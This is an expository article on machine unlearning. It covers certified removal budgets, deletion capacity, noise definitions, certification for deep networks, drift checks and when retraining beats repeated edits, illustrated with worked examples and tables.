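A developer who keeps editing a model may need to retrain it when a proof of removal no longer holds, when the model behaves measurably differently from a retrained one, or when further edits would take longer than retraining. A model can reach these limits after very different numbers of edits. For one image classifier, about 260 separate edits took as long as one retraining run, but the proof of removal held for more than 10,000.

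### Certified removal and its budget

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) develops certified removal for linear models such as logistic regression. For every set of possible parameters, the probability that the edited model's parameters fall in the set must be between e^−ε and e^ε times the probability that a retrained model's do. With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%. A weaker version adds δ, which is roughly the probability that this limit fails.

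Parameters that are only close to the retrained ones do not meet the definition. Guo and colleagues give the example of a regression in which each training example has its own feature, and therefore its own weight. Retraining without an example leaves its weight at exactly zero, so even a tiny weight remaining after an edit reveals that the model was trained on that example.

They hide such traces with noise during training. To the summed loss they add the term bᵀθ, where b is a random vector whose entries have standard deviation σ. Suppose an edit leaves a gradient residual u. The edited parameters are then the exact minimum of the retained-data loss with b − u in place of b. A retraining run could have drawn b − u, and if u is short compared with σ, that draw was almost as likely as b. The edited model therefore gives little evidence that an edit took place. The guarantee holds as long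 as the residual is no longer than

σε / c, with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

This limit is the removal budget. To track how much of it they have used, Guo and colleagues add up upper bounds on the residuals. Their method is the deleted-gradient Newton update, which does not correct earlier errors. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and the penalty (λn/2)‖θ‖², the worst-case bounds are

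one deletion: 1 / (λ²(n − 1))

m deletions in one update: m² / (λ²(n − m))

The total therefore grows linearly with the number of examples deleted one by one, but quadratically with the size of a batch, because a batch update computes the Hessian only once. If the next update would push the total over the budget, the algorithm retrains on the remaining data with a new random vector, which resets the total to zero.

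Suppose n = 100,000, σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Then c is 4.39 and the budget is 2.28. The table shows how many deletions this budget allows.

| Penalty λ | Bound for one deletion | Deletions before retraining, one by one | Largest single batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 22 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | about 2,250 | 47 |

A penalty ten times as strong allows about a hundred times as many deletions. But strong penalties and large amounts of noise both make the model less accurate, even before anyone asks for a deletion.

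In practice the budget lasts much longer than these worst-case figures suggest. Guo and colleagues also compute a bound from the actual data at each update. On handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst case, and the true residual was much lower still. A spent budget may therefore reflect a loose bound rather than a large error in the model, and a better proof can postpone retraining even if the model stays the same. In *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a limit on information leakage that grows linearly with the number of requests, whereas an earlier analysis of a closely related method had it growing exponentially.

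How fast the budget runs out also depends on which examples people delete. In a classifier that separates 3s from 8s, Guo and colleagues found that deleting oddly shaped digits changed the parameters most and deleting typical ones changed them least. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) found that the noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between examples. They set the noise separately for each request, but their guarantee does not directly cover a sequence of requests. They also warn that certificates for Newton updates assume that training reached an exact minimum and may become vacuous if it stopped early.

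In their largest experiment, Guo and colleagues classified a million photographs of scenes. Supporting more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 lowered test accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. These times cover only a linear classifier, because the image features came from a network trained on other, public data.

For least squares the budget never runs out, because the Newton update leaves no residual.

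### How many deletions, and whose

A certificate limits what the edited model reveals about deleted data, but the model may still become inaccurate. Sekhari and colleagues introduced deletion capacity in 2021 to measure this. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates it as the largest number of examples a certified method can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within a chosen distance of the best possible. Training with differential privacy can give a method some capacity because it limits the effect of any single example, so a few deletions require no edit. Huang and Canonne worked out how much capacity this approach can achieve in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023).

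Retraining does not always help once a model has passed its capacity. According to *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022), Sekhari and colleagues constructed a problem with an upper limit that applies to every certified method, even those with access to all the retained data, such as full retraining.

The number of points that can be deleted depends heavily on which points they are. Suppose we take 100,000 random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, estimate its mean with the loss ½(x − θ)², and allow the expected loss to exceed its minimum by 0.001. If we delete draws at random, we can delete 99,500 of them, because the average of the remaining 500 still meets the limit. If we delete the largest values first, we can delete only about 1,800, even with exact retraining.

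Real deletion requests are unlikely to be random. According to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), they are likely to depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles, and on the data itself. They may also depend on the published model. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of security researchers who demonstrate a privacy attack on a minority group, whose members then ask for their data to be deleted.

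Adaptive deletion requests, which depend on previously published models, can invalidate a certificate. The proof by Guo and colleagues requires a bound on the residual that does not depend on the random vector b. But the published model depends on b, so if people request deletion because of its predictions, the choice of deleted examples also depends on b. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Gupta and colleagues extend guarantees for fixed sequences of requests to adaptive ones by using differential privacy to limit how much the published models reveal about the algorithm's random choices.

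Collecting all deletion requests before publishing a new model avoids the problem, but it can harm the people concerned. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* describes a man whose personal information appears in a model's output only after the company has processed everyone's requests and published the final version, when he can no longer react.

### The number of steps depends on the definition

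Whether one Newton step is enough also depends on the definition of "almost indistinguishable". For convex models with about as many parameters as training examples, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting even a single example takes two steps. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026) showed that one step is enough in the same setting under a different definition.

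The two definitions require different noise. Zou and colleagues limit the ratio of probabilities for every set of models, as Guo and colleagues do, and use noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution. If the model has p parameters and the edited parameters are within τ of the retrained ones, the average length of this noise is pτ/ε. Pandey and colleagues use normal noise, which has a length of about √p τ/ε. With 10,000 parameters, the heavier-tailed noise is a hundred times as long as the normal noise, and it spoils the predictions unless another Newton step makes τ much smaller.

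The normal noise is shorter partly because its guarantee is weaker at the same ε. The definition used by Pandey and colleagues requires that telling an edited model from a retrained one be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean ε. With ε = 1, an observer who wrongly flags 5% of retrained models as edited could correctly identify up to 26% of edited ones, compared with at most 14% under the probability-ratio definition.

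Shang and colleagues showed that it also matters whether the guarantee covers each published model separately or all of them together. The same edited model can therefore pass under one definition and need further optimization under the other.

### What can be certified in deep networks

These budgets do not carry over to deep networks. Guo and colleagues' proof treats the edited parameters as the result of retraining with b − u. This works because a convex loss with a penalty has only one point with zero gradient, but a deep network has many, and retraining might end at a different one. The bounds also divide by λ², where λ is a guaranteed minimum curvature, and deep networks have no positive minimum. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported. They suggest that a proof may have to show that deletions do not push the model out of its local minimum, but the earlier example with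 the vanishing minimum shows that they can.

Developers can avoid this by certifying removal only for a linear last layer, as in the experiment with photographs of scenes. If the earlier layers learned from private data, the developer can train them with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues combined the two methods on images of house numbers, with ε of about 0.1 and support for ten removals, and reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% when they trained the whole network with differential privacy.

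Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, certify a whole network without assuming anything about the shape of its loss. They shorten the original parameter vector to a length of at most C₀, then take T gradient steps on the retained data. At each step they limit the length of the gradient to C₁ and add random noise to the parameters. The proof compares this with the same procedure applied to a model that never used the deleted data. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and with learning rate η the limited gradients can push the runs apart by at most 2ηC₁ per step. The noise therefore has to hide a gap of known maximum size. In the simplest version, its variance per parameter at each step is

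9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T)

More steps spread the noise out, but they also give the runs more time to separate. The variance is lowest at T = C₀/(ηC₁).

The noise wipes out much of what the network has learned. In one test on CIFAR-10, Koloskova and colleagues used a refined formula on a network of 20,000 parameters, setting C₀ to 20 and the noise's standard deviation to 0.25. The noise in a single step then has a length of about 35, which is longer than the initial parameter vector. Accuracy fell to almost zero during the 30 noisy steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data then restored it, and within about one epoch the network was ahead of one retrained from scratch.

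The method saves less time over retraining as the required accuracy rises. After deleting a tenth of CIFAR-10, it reached 40% accuracy in 10 epochs, while retraining took 18. It took 23 epochs to reach 50%, and retraining took 30. With a small network on top of public image features, it reached 60% on the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, and retraining took 34. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may be the better choice with enough computing power, and that larger models are harder to certify. At the same standard deviation, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The method's guarantee also excludes adaptive deletion requests.

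Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, go back to a saved checkpoint instead. If training took T steps, they return to the parameters from K steps before the end, take K steps on the retained data and add noise to the result. They assume full-batch gradient descent, a limit on the length of each example's gradient, and a limit L on how fast that gradient can change. When the number of deleted examples m is small, the required noise is proportional to

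(m / (nε)) [(1 + ηL)ᵀ − (1 + ηL)ᴷ]

If the method repeats all T training steps (K = T), it needs no noise and becomes full retraining. For smaller K, the exponential growth means that the guarantee requires either a lot of noise or repeating most of the run. If ηL = 0.01 and T = 1,000, repeating the second half of the run reduces the noise by less than 1%, and halving the noise requires repeating about 93% of the run.

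Under the formula, with fixed noise and fixed K, ε grows in proportion to the total number of deletions, so the developer must eventually go back further in training, add more noise or accept a weaker guarantee. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan estimated the two limits by sampling and trained on large batches instead of the full dataset, so the guarantees for those networks do not strictly follow from the theorem.

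### Signs that the model has drifted

If no certificate is available, a developer has to judge the edited model by measurements. The gradient residual on the retained data takes the least compute to measure. In a strongly convex model, dividing it by the smallest curvature gives an upper limit on the distance to the retrained parameters, and Shang and colleagues use this limit to decide when to continue optimizing. In a deep network, a residual well above its value at the end of the original training means the edits have probably moved the model away from a minimum, but a low residual does not show that retraining would end nearby.

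High accuracy on the deleted examples is not a reliable warning sign either, because a retrained model may get some of them right by generalizing from the rest (*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, 2026). Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, measured this effect by deleting one example from artificial data with groups of similar examples, then retraining. The median error on the deleted example was 0.326 times the original model's test error if no similar example remained, and 0.041 times if one did.

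Forcing the model to fail on deleted data can violate a certificate. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 and retraining leaves an expected loss of 0.1 on a deleted example. Polat and colleagues prove that, with δ = 0, an edited model can have an expected loss of 0.5 on that example only if the certificate's ε is at least ln 5, or about 1.6.

Mu and Klabjan's results may include a case of such overshooting. They deleted some people's photographs from a network that classifies faces by gender, and measured performance with a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the deleted photographs, the original network scored 0.999, a fully retrained network scored 0.946, and one of the edited networks scored 0.900. They count a larger drop as better unlearning, but the retrained network is closer than the edited one to what the deletion should produce. Much of the extra drop may come from the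 added noise, which also lowered the score on test data.

A developer therefore needs a retrained model as a reference and the unedited model as a control. In a stable model trained on many examples, one deletion changes the predictions so little that leaving the model unedited can look like a successful edit.

We can judge the gap against the spread between retraining runs, as the table does for results from Bui and colleagues. The spread is the standard deviation over three runs for FashionMNIST and five for the others.

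| Test and method | Measure | Retraining | Edited model | Gap divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, one class, exact cubic | Retained accuracy | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| FashionMNIST, one class, stochastic cubic | Retained accuracy | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 90.9 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-18, five rounds, stochastic cubic | Retained accuracy | 91.2 ± 7.4 | 90.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2, five rounds, stochastic cubic | ROUGE on retained questions | 0.573 ± 0.034 | 0.484 | 2.6 |
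| Llama-2, five rounds, stochastic cubic | ROUGE on deleted questions | 0.390 ± 0.004 | 0.455 | 16 |

By this standard, the strongest reason to retrain Llama-2 is the information it retains about the deleted questions. The ResNet-18 result is less reassuring than it looks, because with a spread of 7.4 points the edited network could have lost seven points and still passed. That spread reflects which class each run deleted as well as the random seed. The standard does not work when every retrained model gives the same result. All the retrained ResNets scored zero on the deleted class, so the developer has to choose in advance how far above zero an edited one may score.

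The retrained model used as a reference also needs enough training. In tests on recommender systems, *ERASE* (2026) found that some edited models matched or beat retrained ones, and attributes this to the one-day limit on every training run. The edited models had started from a fully trained model, while the retrained ones had started from scratch.

A developer who has trained a good reference model can publish it in place of the edited model. An occasional comparison therefore requires little beyond the retraining, and it shows whether the next series of edits can be longer or should be shorter. Between comparisons, Deng and colleagues' error proxy might help identify the deletions most likely to go wrong, although they tested it only on small networks.

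### When retraining is faster

An accurate edit is not worth making if retraining is faster. In Bui and colleagues' test on the small FashionMNIST network, retraining took 61 seconds, while one exact cubic Newton step took 6,355 seconds, about 104 times as long. The stochastic version took 36 seconds, and the table gives its break-even point on four tasks.

| Network and data | Retraining (seconds) | One edit (seconds) | Edits in the time of one retraining run |
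|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 61 | 36 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 125 | 42 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2, invented questions | 901 | 340 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2, news articles | 4,792 | 85 | 56 |

If deletion requests can wait, one full retraining run can handle all of them. For ResNet-18, three separate edits take as long as one such run, which needs no approximation. A single edit can also handle several requests at once, but its error grows with the amount of data deleted.

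If each request needs an immediate answer, suppose the developer makes k edits and retrains at the next request. With e for the time of an edit and R for that of a retraining run, the average time per request is

(ke + R) / (k + 1)

For ResNet-18, the average is 56 seconds with five edits between retraining runs and 49 with ten, and it can never fall below 42. Retraining after every fifth edit therefore takes a third more time than never retraining, a modest increase for resetting the error. For the news articles, the average is 870 seconds with five edits, 309 with twenty and 132 with a hundred, so postponing retraining saves much more time.

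These calculations leave out memory use and the time needed to choose settings and check the results. Editing ResNet-18 took about twice as much memory as retraining it. *ERASE* suggests that an editing method is efficient enough for practical use if it is at least 1,000 times faster than retraining. The stochastic method falls short of that standard on all four tasks.

The Llama-2 figures cover only fine-tuning. Bui and colleagues cite a reported cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, and at that price almost any edit is cheaper than retraining. Only a failed guarantee or a measured change in behaviour would justify retraining such a model.

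None of these studies supports a universal schedule, such as retraining after a fixed number of edits or once a fixed share of the data has been deleted. The certified budgets depend on the penalty, the noise and the deleted examples, and the break-even points in the table differ by a factor of more than 30.

Retraining also requires storing all the retained data, which *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) calls the main drawback of retraining. Editing does not fully avoid this need. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different results after the same deletion. For example, the numbers 1 to 10 have an average of 5.5, and so do the numbers 1 and 10 alone. Deleting the 10 should give 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, and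 no formula that uses only the average and the deleted number can get both right.

### Retraining only part of the model

A developer who plans for deletions before training can reduce the computation that retraining requires. SISA, a method that Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' outputs into a prediction. When someone asks to delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This removes the example's influence exactly and doesn't require a Hessian or a convex loss.

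With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on about 5% of the data. This advantage over full retraining shrinks when requests arrive together. Twenty random deletions affect 64% of the shards on average, and sixty affect 95%, so a large batch takes almost as much work as full retraining. If the developer can predict which data people are likely to delete together, putting it in the same shard would help.

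However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Bui and colleagues note that such ensembles take a lot of storage and may perform worse when the networks and datasets are large. The method also doesn't help with a single network already trained on all the data.

Adaptive requests can break this guarantee too. If the predictions reveal which examples share a shard, people may request deletion because of the random split, and the remaining data then carries information about that split. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey of the field, Gupta and colleagues therefore combined a variant of SISA with differentially private aggregation of the models' outputs. Their guarantee covers deep networks and adaptive requests, but the privacy step adds noise to the predictions.
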